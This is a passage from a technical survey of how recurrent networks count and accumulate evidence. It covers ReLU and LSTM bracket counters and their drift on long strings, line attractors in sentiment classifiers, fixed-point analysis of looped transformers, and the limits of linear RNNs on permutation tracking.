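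The other standard objection is noise. Maass and Orponen proved that a network that stays reliable under noise at every string length can recognize only regular languages. Wiles, Blair and Bodén accept this and reply that noise makes errors gradually more likely as strings get longer, which is also how people fail. The theorem also doesn't support the 100-state automaton. With a contraction of 0.775, the states after 18 and 20 a's are only 0.4% of the starting distance apart, so noise large enough to disrupt the count also mixes up the automaton's states.

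A third description, a counter machine with a stated limit, avoids much of the dispute. In *WATCHING THE TRANSIENTS*, Rodriguez and Elman (1999) call their network a "limited counter". Wiles and Elman had rejected the idea of a counter because neither unit's activation tracked the total, and *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* objected that the count can't be separated from the rest of the network's state. Neither point prevents a faithful grouping of hidden states by the number of a's read or b's remaining, wherever those states lie. Up to the limit, each symbol then moves the count up or down by one, as in a counter machine. Finding the limit still requires the eigenvalues or a test on longer strings.

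## Single-cell counters that drift on long bracket strings

The two-unit networks had to fit every count into a bounded space, so higher counts were closer and closer together. A ReLU cell's activation has no upper limit, so it can rise by a fixed amount for every opening bracket and fall by the same amount for every closing one. A network with one such cell is about the simplest counter that in principle has no maximum count.

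In the standard test, the network reads a string of one kind of bracket and must report after every symbol whether any bracket is still open. El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023), in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, worked out which weights make a single cell do this perfectly, then checked whether training produces them.

### Three conditions for exact counting

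The hidden state h is a single number that starts at 0. The two update maps are

"(" : h → max(0, Uh + a)
")" : h → max(0, Uh + b)

and the network accepts a string if h ends at 0. Because h can't go below zero, a correct cell ignores any closing bracket that has no partner, so it accepts "())" as well as "()". El-Naggar and colleagues prove that the cell is right on every string if and only if

- b = −a, so the two steps are equal and opposite;
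- a > 0;
- U = 1.

If the conditions hold, h is always a times the number of open brackets. The proof in the other direction feeds the cell particular strings:

1. After "(", h must be positive, so a > 0. After ")", it must be 0, so b ≤ 0. After "((", h = a(1 + U) must be positive, so U > −1.
2. After n opening and n closing brackets, h must be 0. If U were above 1, aUⁿ would eventually outgrow b and leave h positive.
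3. After n opening and n − 1 closing brackets, h must be positive. If U were between −1 and 1, h would level off near a/(1 − U) however many brackets opened, and a long enough run of closing brackets would bring it to 0 too early. So U = 1.
4. With U = 1, n pairs leave n(a + b), so a + b can't be positive. But n opening and n − 1 closing brackets leave na + (n − 1)b, which has to be positive for every n, so a + b can't be negative either.

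(Step 3 assumes that b is below 0. If b were 0, "()" would require U ≤ 0 and "(()" would require U > 0.)

*Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2023) derives U = 1 and b = −a for a linear cell, which has no floor at zero, from six strings of at most four symbols. A linear cell that passes an exact test for zero on those six strings therefore counts correctly at every length. Trained networks instead compare h with a threshold, and this tolerance hides small errors on short strings.

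### How a small error in U grows

While h is positive, U is the eigenvalue of both maps, so exact counting requires a neutral direction (U = 1). The table shows the effect of a 0.1% error in U when a = 1 and b = −1.

| Symbols read | Open brackets | h, U = 0.999 | h, U = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 opening | 100 | 95.2 | 105.1 |
| then 50 closing | 50 | 41.8 | 59.3 |
| then 90 closing | 10 | 0.9 | 20.9 |
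| then 91 closing | 9 | 0 | 19.9 |
| then 100 closing | 0 | 0 | 11.0 |

With U = 0.999, the counter reaches zero at the 91st closing bracket, while nine brackets are still open. With U = 1.001, it doesn't reach zero until the 112th closing bracket.

At each step, the cell with U = 0.999 loses a thousandth of its current value, so the total loss depends on how high the count has been and for how long. If U = 1 − δ, then h is about 1 − δn² after n opening and n − 1 closing brackets. With a threshold of 0.5, the cell still detects the last open bracket only if δ is below about 1/(2n²). This limit is 0.0008 for a string of 50 symbols and 0.000002 for one of 1,000, so short training strings constrain U very little. In the experiments on linear cells, networks trained on strings of two, four and eight symbols averaged 69%, 89% and 93% on strings of 50, and their weights moved closer to the exact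 conditions as the training strings got longer.

Random strings are even easier for a counter than fully nested ones. In a typical string from the training set of El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues, the number of open brackets averages 4.1 and peaks at 8.5. In a typical string from their 1,000-symbol set, it averages 27 and peaks at 56.

### Training on 50 symbols and testing on 1,000

The training set contained 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols. A test string counted as correct only if the network's output was correct after every symbol. Training minimized either squared error or cross-entropy and started from either random weights or the exact ones. The accuracies below are averages over the runs that converged.

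| Starting weights and loss | Runs that converged | 2–50 symbols | 52–100 symbols | 1,000 symbols | First failure at symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, no training | – | 100% | 100% | 100% | none |
| Random, squared error | 12 of 35 | 91.6% | 62.4% | 0.4% | 846 |
| Random, cross-entropy | 6 of 10 | 97.7% | 83.9% | 8.3% | 848 |
| Exact, squared error | 10 of 10 | 95.2% | 76.1% | 1.2% | 905 |
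| Exact, cross-entropy | 10 of 10 | 100% | 95.5% | 2.9% | 844 |

No trained network met the three conditions exactly. The last column makes the networks look better than they are, because a first failure around symbol 846 doesn't mean the count was right until then. The output shows only whether h is close to zero, so a count that is off by five doesn't affect it while 30 brackets are open. The error shows up in the output only when the string nears balance.

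Length alone doesn't cause the failures. El-Naggar and colleagues also made a version of each test set in which they changed about half of the opening brackets to closing ones. The networks that scored 0.4% on the original strings of 1,000 symbols scored 99.0% on these. The altered strings typically have at most about seven brackets open at once, and none open at 63% of positions. Surplus closing brackets also push h down until the max function sets it to exactly zero, which erases any accumulated error. Someone who tested the networks only on these strings would have had reason to conclude that they can count.

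### Why training leaves the exact solution

The bottom two rows of the table are the most surprising, because those networks started with perfect weights and training made them worse. To find out why, El-Naggar and colleagues measured both losses on a grid of weights around the exact solution, with a between 0.98 and 1.02 and U between 0.9995 and 1.0005. The first failure came latest at the exact weights, but neither loss was lowest there.

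A small calculation shows how this can happen. The target output is 0 when no bracket is open and 1 otherwise, but the network computes its output with a sigmoid function, which never quite reaches either value. With an output weight of 1 and an output bias of −0.5, the exact network outputs 0.38 when no bracket is open and 0.62 when one is, so the loss would be lower if these were further apart. Increasing a slightly, say to 1.01, raises h by 0.01 for every opening bracket read so far. This makes the output worse when the string returns to balance, but improves it by about as much one symbol earlier, when one bracket is open. It also improves the output at every other position with open brackets, so the loss falls on any string with nesting.

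The altered network still classifies every training string correctly, because none has more than 25 opening brackets. It would fail the first time a string returned to balance after more than 50 opening brackets. Training can also lower the loss by increasing the output weight, which pushes the outputs toward 0 and 1. But this works with any recurrent weights that separate balanced from unbalanced training strings, so it doesn't move the recurrent weights toward their exact values.

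Training adjusts all the weights at once rather than only increasing a. The trained networks tended to have an opening step slightly smaller than the closing step and a U slightly above 1. These two errors partly cancel.

The size of the training steps may also contribute. El-Naggar and colleagues used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.01, so the first update moves each weight by about 0.01, more than ten times the error in U that a fully nested string of 50 symbols allows. A network that starts at the exact weights would therefore leave them at once, even if they were a minimum of the loss. The grid is better evidence of a mismatch between the loss and the task because it involves no training steps.

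In the doctoral thesis *What Really Counts*, El-Naggar (2024) built a counter into the network. The counter is a module that can hold only non-negative whole numbers, and it has artificial gradients so that the rest of the network can learn to use it. Networks with the module did better than standard ones.

### LSTMs that undercount

LSTMs are much easier to train for this task. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues trained ten of them on strings of up to 50 symbols (*LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, 2019). Nine made no mistakes on 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 symbols, and the tenth made one. Suzgun and colleagues concluded that LSTMs can perform "unbounded dynamic counting".

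El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, repeated the experiment with strings of 1,000 symbols. None of their ten LSTMs classified any string correctly. On average, the LSTMs first failed at symbol 917, the ReLU networks at 872 and the GRUs at 473. The ReLU networks varied much more than the LSTMs, and one of them classified 4% of the strings correctly.

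An LSTM keeps its count in a memory cell c, which it updates by

c → f·c + i·g

where g is the proposed step, between −1 and 1, and f and i are gates between 0 and 1. The forget gate f plays the role of U. Since f comes from a sigmoid function, it is always below 1 in exact arithmetic, so the LSTM has the same leak as the ReLU cell with U = 0.999. On 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, most of the LSTMs reached zero shortly before the end, as a leak would predict. The ReLU networks, whose U can be above 1, mostly failed at the last symbol with some of the count left over.

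Weiss and colleagues argued that LSTMs and ReLU networks can count without limit at finite precision, while GRUs and tanh networks can't. A GRU's new state is a weighted average of its old state and a proposal between −1 and 1, so it never leaves that range. An LSTM's memory cell can grow by 1 at every step if its gates are saturated, meaning so close to 0 or 1 that the difference doesn't matter. Finite precision helps because, in 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 17, and a forget gate at exactly 1 doesn't leak any of the count.

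El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde rarely found saturated gates in their trained networks. A gate reaches 0.999 with an input of only 6.9, and the sigmoid's slope shrinks as the gate approaches 1, so gradient descent moves it more and more slowly. Training for 100 epochs instead of 30 did not help. With f at 0.999, the memory cell can't grow beyond 1,000, so the trained LSTM is bounded and its advantage over the GRU is one of degree.

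Steps of unequal size can outweigh a small leak and determine the direction of the error. The LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained began to overcount, accepting one b too many, which they attribute to unequal steps such as +0.99 and −0.98.

Even a network that hardly counts can reach high accuracy. In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024), Dave, Giles and colleagues trained LSTMs to recognize aⁿbⁿcⁿ and varied the strings the networks had to reject. They also froze an LSTM's random weights and trained only the output layer.

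| Strings to reject | Fully trained LSTM | Random LSTM, trained output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| A limited number of edits from a correct string | 90.2% | 78.6% |
| Near misses, such as one b too many and one a too few | 74.4% | 74.5% |

On near misses, training the recurrent weights made no difference on average, although the best trained network reached 87.5%. Dave and colleagues also found that in LSTMs trained on brackets, the memory cell counted steadily through a run of opening brackets, but the count collapsed when a closing bracket arrived.

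### Networks with proofs for every length

Changing the training objective can favor exact counting. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, minimized the total number of bits needed to encode the network and to encode the training data with the network's help. Each weight is a fraction, and simple fractions have short codes. A weight of 1 takes 7 bits, while 0.999, or 999/1000, takes 43. Replacing a recurrent weight of 1 with 0.999 therefore reduces the total only if it shortens the encoding of the data by more than 36 bits.

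This objective has no usable gradient, because the code length jumps as a weight changes. So Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the better ones. The algorithm also adds and removes units, so the networks can stay very small.

For aⁿbⁿ, the algorithm found a network that counts with a single hidden unit. Each a contributes 2 and a bias subtracts 1 at every step, so the count goes up by 1 on a and down by 1 on b. Lan and colleagues traced the value of every unit through each phase of a string and proved that the predicted probabilities are correct to within a millionth for every n. They found a similar network for balanced brackets from 500 training strings. It provably gives zero probability to a closing bracket when no bracket is open, and to the end of the string when a bracket is still open. Its other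 probabilities are less accurate, because the probability of another opening bracket falls with depth when it should stay constant. With two kinds of brackets, which require a stack, the best network was 99.3% accurate, and the search never found an exact one.

In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) applied the same objective to an ordinary LSTM. They built an LSTM by hand that counts aⁿbⁿ exactly, using weights of 127 to saturate the gates. They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, on strings with n up to 21. The best trained network was correct up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. It had almost the same cross-entropy on the training data as the exact network, 0.358. L2 regularization, which penalizes large squared weights, strongly favors the trained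 network, because the exact one needs large weights to keep its gates shut or fully open. Description length favors the exact network, at about 3,900 compared with 5,900 for the trained one.

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) extends this comparison by starting the search from exact networks for six languages. With description length as the objective, the genetic algorithm kept these networks or found smaller ones that were nearly as good. With L1, L2 or no regularization, it drifted to networks that fit the training data better and the test data worse. For balanced brackets, the test loss ended 0.1% above the optimum with description length and 7.5% to 15.1% above it with the alternatives. Gradient descent also moved away from the exact weights, though by less. The bracket test covers only strings of up to 10 symbols,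 so these figures don't measure drift over 1,000 symbols. Starting from the exact network also shows only that the objective keeps a good solution, which is easier than finding one.

Another recent approach gives the network more information during training. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) trains agents on step-by-step traces of addition and multiplication, using numbers of at most five digits. The agents made no errors on the longest numbers tested. They write down symbols as they work, so the hidden state doesn't have to hold the whole number, and a finite set of well-separated states can be enough. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) tests ten random pairs of numbers at each length it tries, up to a cap. It notes that passing at the cap doesn't guarantee success on all shorter inputs, and it treats proofs that a controller matches an extracted finite-state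 machine separately.

### Exact counters and leaky ones

The ReLU cell with exact weights is a counter machine. Grouping its hidden states by h/a, with one class for each number of open brackets, describes it faithfully. The hand-built LSTM is also a counter machine once its gates round to 0 and 1, and so are the description-length networks that come with proofs. All of them depend on exact arithmetic because their counting direction is neutral, so it doesn't remove errors.

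The networks trained by gradient descent only resemble counter machines. With U = 0.999, h is about 8.96 after nine opening brackets, but 0 after 100 opening and 91 closing brackets. Both strings leave nine brackets open, but the network gives different answers, so grouping its states by the number of open brackets isn't faithful. This grouping works only while the strings are short or shallow enough to keep the drift under the threshold.

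The three numbers a, b and U, together with the output threshold, describe the ReLU cell better than a counter machine does. They are just as easy to read, and they predict which strings the network will get wrong. An LSTM's gates can change with its state, so no single leak rate describes it exactly. Still, measuring the forget gate and the two step sizes would give an early warning of errors on longer strings, which a test on 100 symbols can't.

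## Sentiment networks that add up evidence along a line of fixed points

A network that classifies reviews as positive or negative has to keep a running total, much like a bracket counter. But its steps vary in size, because "superb" should count for more than "decent", and the answer depends only on which side of a boundary the total ends up. Networks trained on this task store the total as a position along a line of hidden states that barely change without new input. Researchers found the line by searching for fixed points, without clustering hidden states or extracting an automaton.

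### Searching for hidden states that barely move

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, describe the search. It starts from a trained network and leaves the weights alone:

1. Run the network on typical inputs and save the hidden states it visits.
2. Hold the input constant, often at zero, and adjust one of the saved states by numerical optimization to reduce q = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖².
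3. Repeat from many saved states. Besides the fixed points, where q is zero, keep the slow points, where q is merely tiny.
4. Compute the Jacobian at each point, and read from its eigenvalues which directions contract, which are neutral and which expand.

Simply running the network would find the attracting fixed points but not the saddles, because the state soon leaves a saddle along its expanding direction.

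Slow points matter because a network only has to hold its state for as long as the task lasts. For example, the map h → h + h² + 0.0001 has no fixed point, but q is smallest at h = 0, where the state moves by 0.0001 per step. A state that starts there moves only about 0.005 in 50 steps, so it is practically fixed for a 50-word text.

Sussillo and Barak tried the method on one task with discrete memories and one with graded memories. In the first, a network of 1,000 units had to remember three bits, and brief pulses could set each bit to +1 or −1. They found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits, and most of the others were saddles with a single expanding direction. When they gradually increased the size of a pulse, the trajectory came closer to a saddle and then switched to the next attractor. An eight-state automaton describes this network well.

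In the second task, a network of 100 units had to output the average of the last two pulses, which could take any value in a range. The search found a two-dimensional surface of slow points with only two true fixed points on it. States on the surface drifted, but the drift became visible in simulations of 1,000 seconds, whereas a normal trial took about 30 seconds. This network has no natural set of discrete memories.

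### Review classifiers with a line attractor

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to LSTMs, GRUs, update gate RNNs and simple recurrent networks. They trained each type on 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and the 11,855 sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

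The main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in its hidden states. With the input set to zero, a search found about 500 approximate fixed points, spread along a curve that ran in the same direction as the output weights. "Amazing" pushed the state toward one end and "horrible" toward the other, while neutral words hardly moved it.

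Near a fixed point, the linear approximation splits the effect of a word into separate parts. If the network reads a word k steps before the end of the review, the word changes the final hidden state by

Σₐ λₐᵏ rₐ (ℓₐ · Jx)

Jx is the immediate push that the word x gives to the state. For each eigenvalue λₐ, the left eigenvector ℓₐ measures how much of the push enters that mode, and the right eigenvector rₐ is the direction in which the mode moves the state. In the LSTM, the largest eigenvalue was close to 1, and its right eigenvector pointed along the line. For this mode, ℓ · Jx was large in magnitude for positive and negative words, with opposite signs, and near zero for neutral ones. So the network adds up word scores, and a word counts about the same wherever it appears.

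Maheswaranathan and colleagues found similar lines in nearly all combinations of architecture and dataset, although the simple network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation. The task may explain much of this agreement. A bag-of-words model, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights in any order, is already almost as accurate as the networks:

| Test accuracy | Bag of words | Simple network | Update gate RNN | GRU | LSTM |
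|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4% | 93.0% | 95.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| IMDB | 88.5% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Stanford Sentiment | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 80.3% | 80.1% |

It beats all four on IMDB. When adding up word scores nearly solves a task, it isn't very surprising that different networks all learn to do it.

The linear approximation explains how the LSTM processes a single word much better than how it processes a whole review. Maheswaranathan and colleagues predicted each next hidden state by linearizing the LSTM around the nearest fixed point, with a typical error of about 10%. These errors accumulated over many steps and the trajectories diverged, so the linearized LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model that they trained directly was only around 3% worse than the LSTM, so the linearized LSTM's lower accuracy comes from approximation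 error rather than a need for nonlinear computation.

### How far back the total reaches

A mode with eigenvalue λ shrinks by a factor of λ at every word. Its time constant, the number of words after which about 37% of an effect remains, is

τ = 1/|ln λ|

which is close to 1/(1 − λ) when λ is just below 1.

| Eigenvalue | Time constant | Words until half is left | Share left after 175 words |
|---|---|---|---|
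| 0.9 | 9.5 words | 7 | 0.000001% |
| 0.99 | about 100 words | 69 | 17% |
| 0.999 | about 1,000 words | 693 | 84% |

The average Yelp review is about 175 words long. In the LSTM, the slowest mode had a time constant of around 1,000 words and the next two around 100, so only a few modes can retain anything from the start of a review.

A leak can change how the network classifies a review. Suppose a review has ten positive words about 150 words before the end and seven equally strong negative words at the end. With λ = 0.99, the positive words count for only 2.2 and the network classifies the review as negative. With λ = 0.999, they count for 8.6 and it classifies the review as positive. These time constants are also hard to measure precisely, because an error of 0.0005 in an eigenvalue of 0.999 would change the estimated time constant from 1,000 words to 2,000 or 670.

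### How "not" changes the words after it

Adding up fixed word scores can't explain how a network handles "not good". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020), shuffling the words of each test review lowered a GRU's accuracy by about 4%, so the network does use word order.

They first trained networks on a toy language in which one word doubles the score of the next word and another reverses the scores of the next four. The trained network again had a line attractor. The two modifier words pushed the state off the line instead of along it, and it stayed off for as long as each word's effect should last, one step for the doubling word and four for the reversing word. Away from the line, the same word pushes the state differently, so "good" moves it toward the negative end after the reversing word.

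Maheswaranathan and Sussillo had no list of modifiers for a GRU trained on Yelp reviews, so they searched for them. They started the network at a point on the line, fed it each of the 10,000 most common words separately, and measured how much the word changed the network's response to the next input. The words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "zero", "two" and "worst". "Zero" makes sense because reviewers write "zero stars".

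Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in the states that negators and intensifiers produced. Negators lie on one side of the plane defined by these directions and intensifiers on the other. The displacement these words cause decays with average time constants of 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other, so after ten words only about 2% and 10% remain. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the two directions from the hidden state at every step, the network no longer handled context but still added up word scores. This is stronger evidence than the shape of the trajectories alone, because it shows that the network's handling of context depends on these directions.

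The first and last words of a review also get extra weight. The GRU starts far from the line, in a state that amplifies the first words as a preceding "extremely" would. The last words have a large temporary effect on the output, which would take about 50 more words to settle. Removing the first effect lowered test accuracy by only 0.17%, and removing the second by adding 50 blank words lowered it by only 0.05%.

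Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then built these findings into the bag-of-words model. They let 400 modifier words change the weights of later words, with an effect that decays exponentially, and did the same for the beginning and end of the review. On Yelp, accuracy rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. On IMDB, the new model beat the GRU with an accuracy of 90.75%. The new model and the GRU could still be wrong about different reviews, but the new model is easy to interpret and comes directly from the analysis of the network.

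### More than two classes

*The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to tasks with several labels. For three exclusive classes, such as news topics, the slow points fill a triangle with one corner per class. The word "football", for example, pushes the state toward the sports corner. The slow points need only two dimensions because the prediction depends only on the differences between the three scores, and two differences determine the third. In general, N exclusive classes give a shape with N − 1 dimensions.

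With other kinds of labels, the slow points form other shapes. They form a plane in networks that predict one to five stars, and something like a cube in networks that can assign several emotions to a text, because each emotion needs its own score. Aitken and colleagues could predict the number of dimensions from word counts in the training data, although strong regularization reduced that number.

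Not all text classifiers fit this pattern. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, trained networks to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven intents, such as finding a film. They found a limited number of separate attractors and saddles, which depended on the type and size of the network. Such requests are often only a few words long, so a long-lasting graded total may be of little use.

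In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026), the hidden states form a distinct cluster for each of the seven intents, which is much closer to what automaton extraction assumes. The clusters for rare intents degrade on a second dataset, where almost 74% of the requests have the same intent.

### What a finite set of sentiment levels loses

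An automaton whose states are levels along the line, such as "very negative", "negative" and "neutral", can miss sentiment that builds up gradually. Suppose the position s runs from −1 to 1, each word changes it to λs plus the word's score, and the levels are 0.1 apart. The automaton has to round s to the nearest level after every word. If the network starts at 0 with λ = 0.999 and reads 30 mildly positive words with a score of 0.02 each, s rises to about 0.59. The automaton rounds back to 0 after each word and stays at neutral.

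This violates the condition for a faithful description. The positions 0 and 0.04 are both in the neutral level, but a word with a score of 0.02 moves only the second across the boundary at 0.05. Moving the boundary doesn't help, because there are always positions just below it. The levels would be exact only if λ were 1 and every score were a whole multiple of the spacing, in which case the network would count like an ideal bracket counter.

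More levels improve the approximation. With spacing w, each rounding error is at most w/2, and the errors add up to at most w/(2(1 − λ)). Keeping the automaton within 0.1 of the network at every length therefore takes about 1,000 levels for λ = 0.99 and 10,000 for λ = 0.999, because the network's memory is longer when λ is closer to 1. On typical reviews the rounding errors would partly cancel. If they were independent, about 70 levels would keep the typical error at 0.1 after 175 words with λ = 0.999. But near the middle of the line, a word with a score below about 0.014 would still leave this automaton's state unchanged.

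Extraction methods can hide the problem. *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN* (2018) applies clustering to networks that read sentences. Clustering divides even a continuous line of states into separate groups, so the resulting diagram looks just like one from a network with real gaps between its states.

One could also force the network to be discrete. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, trained LSTMs to move between a small number of learned hidden states. With ten such states, the error on IMDB was between 9.2% and 11.1%, compared with 10.1% for an ordinary LSTM. This may not mean that ten levels are enough, because an LSTM also has a memory cell, which the method leaves continuous. Wang and colleagues found that memory can shift entirely into this cell, so the graded total may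 have moved there.

The bag-of-words model with modifiers is a better short description than any of these automata. It is symbolic in that it consists of a table of word weights and a rule for combining them, but it adds real numbers instead of moving between a few states.

### Exact lines are fragile, but slow surfaces survive

A line of exact fixed points requires an eigenvalue of exactly 1 at every point along it, and almost any change to the weights breaks this condition. Neuroscientists, who use the same kind of attractor to explain how brains store quantities such as eye position, call this the fine-tuning problem. If exact lines almost never occur, one might object that a line attractor can't be the right description of a trained network.

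Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, reply that the description only has to hold for as long as the task lasts. One of their examples has two units that inhibit each other in continuous time. With c for the strength of the inhibition, the equations are

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − c·x₂)
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − c·x₁)

When c = 1, every state with x₁ + x₂ = 1 and neither unit below zero is a fixed point, so the network can store a number as the difference x₁ − x₂. With c = 0.99, only the middle fixed point remains, and the difference slowly decays toward zero. With c = 1.01, the difference grows until the state reaches one of two attracting fixed points at the ends of the line. In both cases, the state still returns quickly to near the old line, and the difference changes by at most 0.01 per unit of time. The stored number is therefore off by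 at most 0.1 after 10 units of time, but it is lost after 1,000.

Ságodi and colleagues derive the general result from a theorem of Neil Fenichel. If a continuous attractor is bounded, the dynamics are smooth, and nearby states approach it at a rate clearly above zero, then a surface of the same shape remains close to the original after any sufficiently small change to the dynamics. This surface still attracts nearby states, and states move slowly along it. Averaged over starting positions, the memory error after time t is at most t times the fastest drift on the surface. Conversely, if the fastest drift on a slow surface is η, a change no larger than η turns the surface into an exact continuous attractor.

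The theorem depends on a clear gap between fast and slow directions. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) checks this condition for a network trained on a decision task and concludes that the network's slow line persists under small changes to the input parameters. In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest mode lasts only about ten times as long as the next two, so the line probably tolerates only small changes. A surface that includes all three modes might tolerate larger ones.

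Sussillo and Barak had already tried such a change by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.006 to the recurrent weights of their averaging network. The slow surface stayed in roughly the same place, but the network's state drifted faster on it. The mean squared error of the output remained below 0.01.

Ságodi and colleagues also trained simple networks, LSTMs and GRUs to remember an angle, with noise in the hidden state. All the solutions they found had a slow surface, most often a ring on which attracting fixed points alternate with saddles. Over the 256 steps of the task, the error stayed within the predicted bound. Over much longer times without input, the state moves to an attracting fixed point, and the network retains only which fixed point it reached. Networks that performed equally well at 256 steps could therefore have very different errors later, and those with more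 fixed points generally had smaller errors.

A finite list of exact fixed points therefore describes where such a network ends up after a very long time without input, but not how it does the task, during which the state has no time to settle. This also explains how a GRU can have a useful line even though, as *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) notes, earlier analysis found that GRUs can't stably represent exact continuous attractors.

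### Fixed points in current architectures

The method needs a network that applies the same update map repeatedly. Looped language models do this by passing their internal vectors through the same block of transformer layers several times before predicting a token. The fragility argument applies to them too. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that if such a model receives no further input as it loops, it has only isolated fixed points for almost all weights.

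Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for 128 passes on 256 math problems. In three of them, each layer in the loop quickly approached its own fixed point, so the vectors went around the same cycle on every pass. The fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. In three models made by adding loops to ordinary language models, the largest eigenvalue of the linear part of the update was between 0.45 and 0.52 in size. On its own, this part would shrink differences about a thousandfold in ten passes.

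A sentiment network couldn't work this way, because it receives each word only once and needs a neutral direction to retain its effect. The models that settled receive their original input again on every pass, so they can lose all trace of their starting state. In experiments with untrained models, Blayney and colleagues found that all configurations without this repeated input were unstable.

Other looped models don't settle. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) lists reports of orbits and steady drifts, and notes that nobody yet knows whether this motion contributes to the computation. The eigenvalues at a single fixed point may not predict this motion. *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (2026) studies networks of one architecture that lose stability in two ways, one of which leads to rotation. The amount of rotation at rest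 didn't separate the two groups, so telling them apart required tracking the eigenvalues as conditions changed.

The Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that examines an image over 50 internal steps, poses a different difficulty because its fixed points move before its state can reach them. In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan (2026) froze the network's memory at a given step and iterated the resulting map, which converged in 3,055 of 3,072 cases. The fixed points were strongly attracting, with a median largest eigenvalue of 0.15. But the memory changes at every step, which moves the fixed point. The state was on average 5.9 units from the previous step's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one. Untrained versions also had attracting fixed points, so their existence is little evidence of what the network learned. The path of the fixed points is more informative, since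 a simple classifier could identify which of 50 classes an image belonged to from the first fixed point 82% of the time.

Ordinary transformers have different weights in every layer, so a layer's eigenvalues don't determine what happens in the long run. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computes these eigenvalues for Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. It finds that about 98% come in complex pairs, which it interprets as a sign that the layers rotate information. That figure alone is weak evidence, because a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the size for Llama, has about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% of its eigenvalues are also complex.

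## Linear recurrent models that lose track of permutations

In a tanh network or an LSTM, the eigenvalues depend on where the hidden state is, so one update map can contract near some states and expand near others. In many recent recurrent models, they depend only on the input. These models have the update

hₜ = A(xₜ)hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ)

where the input determines the matrix A and the vector b. State-space models such as Mamba have this form, and so do linear attention models such as DeltaNet. Strictly, b makes the update affine, but most researchers call these models linear.

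Linear recurrent models are popular because they are fast to train. Two linear updates in a row combine into a single linear update, so a computer can combine many of them in parallel instead of processing a long text token by token. Several recent large language models mix linear recurrent layers with attention layers. But linearity also prevents these models from correcting certain errors.

### Tracking three objects

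Suppose three objects stand in the order ABC. Swapping the first two gives BAC, swapping the last two then gives BCA, and swapping the first two again gives CBA. The model reads a sequence of such permutations and must report the current order after each one. A six-state automaton does this exactly, with one state for each possible order. The sequence of inputs matters, since swapping the last two objects before the first two gives CAB instead of BCA. Mathematicians call the set of all six permutations S₃. Parity is the simplest task of the same kind, with only two states.

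Some linear models can't represent these tasks. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) shows that parity requires a negative or complex eigenvalue. The original Mamba has only eigenvalues between 0 and 1, so in a single layer a long run of 1s makes the state settle instead of alternating. Mamba's matrices are also diagonal, so each number in the hidden state has its own multiplier. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) proves that a single diagonal layer can't track permutations whose order matters. Two layers can represent S₃, but models still struggled to learn it.

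*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) studies a different limit, which applies even to linear models that can represent the task.

### Why a linear tracker can't correct its errors

Let c_g be the hidden state that represents the order g. The proof has four steps:

1. Take a sequence of inputs that leaves every order as it was, such as the same swap twice. Because linear updates combine into one, the whole sequence acts on the hidden state as F(h) = Ah + b.
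2. An exact tracker has to return each of the six hidden states to itself, so F(c_g) = c_g for every g.
3. Subtracting this equation for two orders g and k removes b and leaves A(c_g − c_k) = c_g − c_k.
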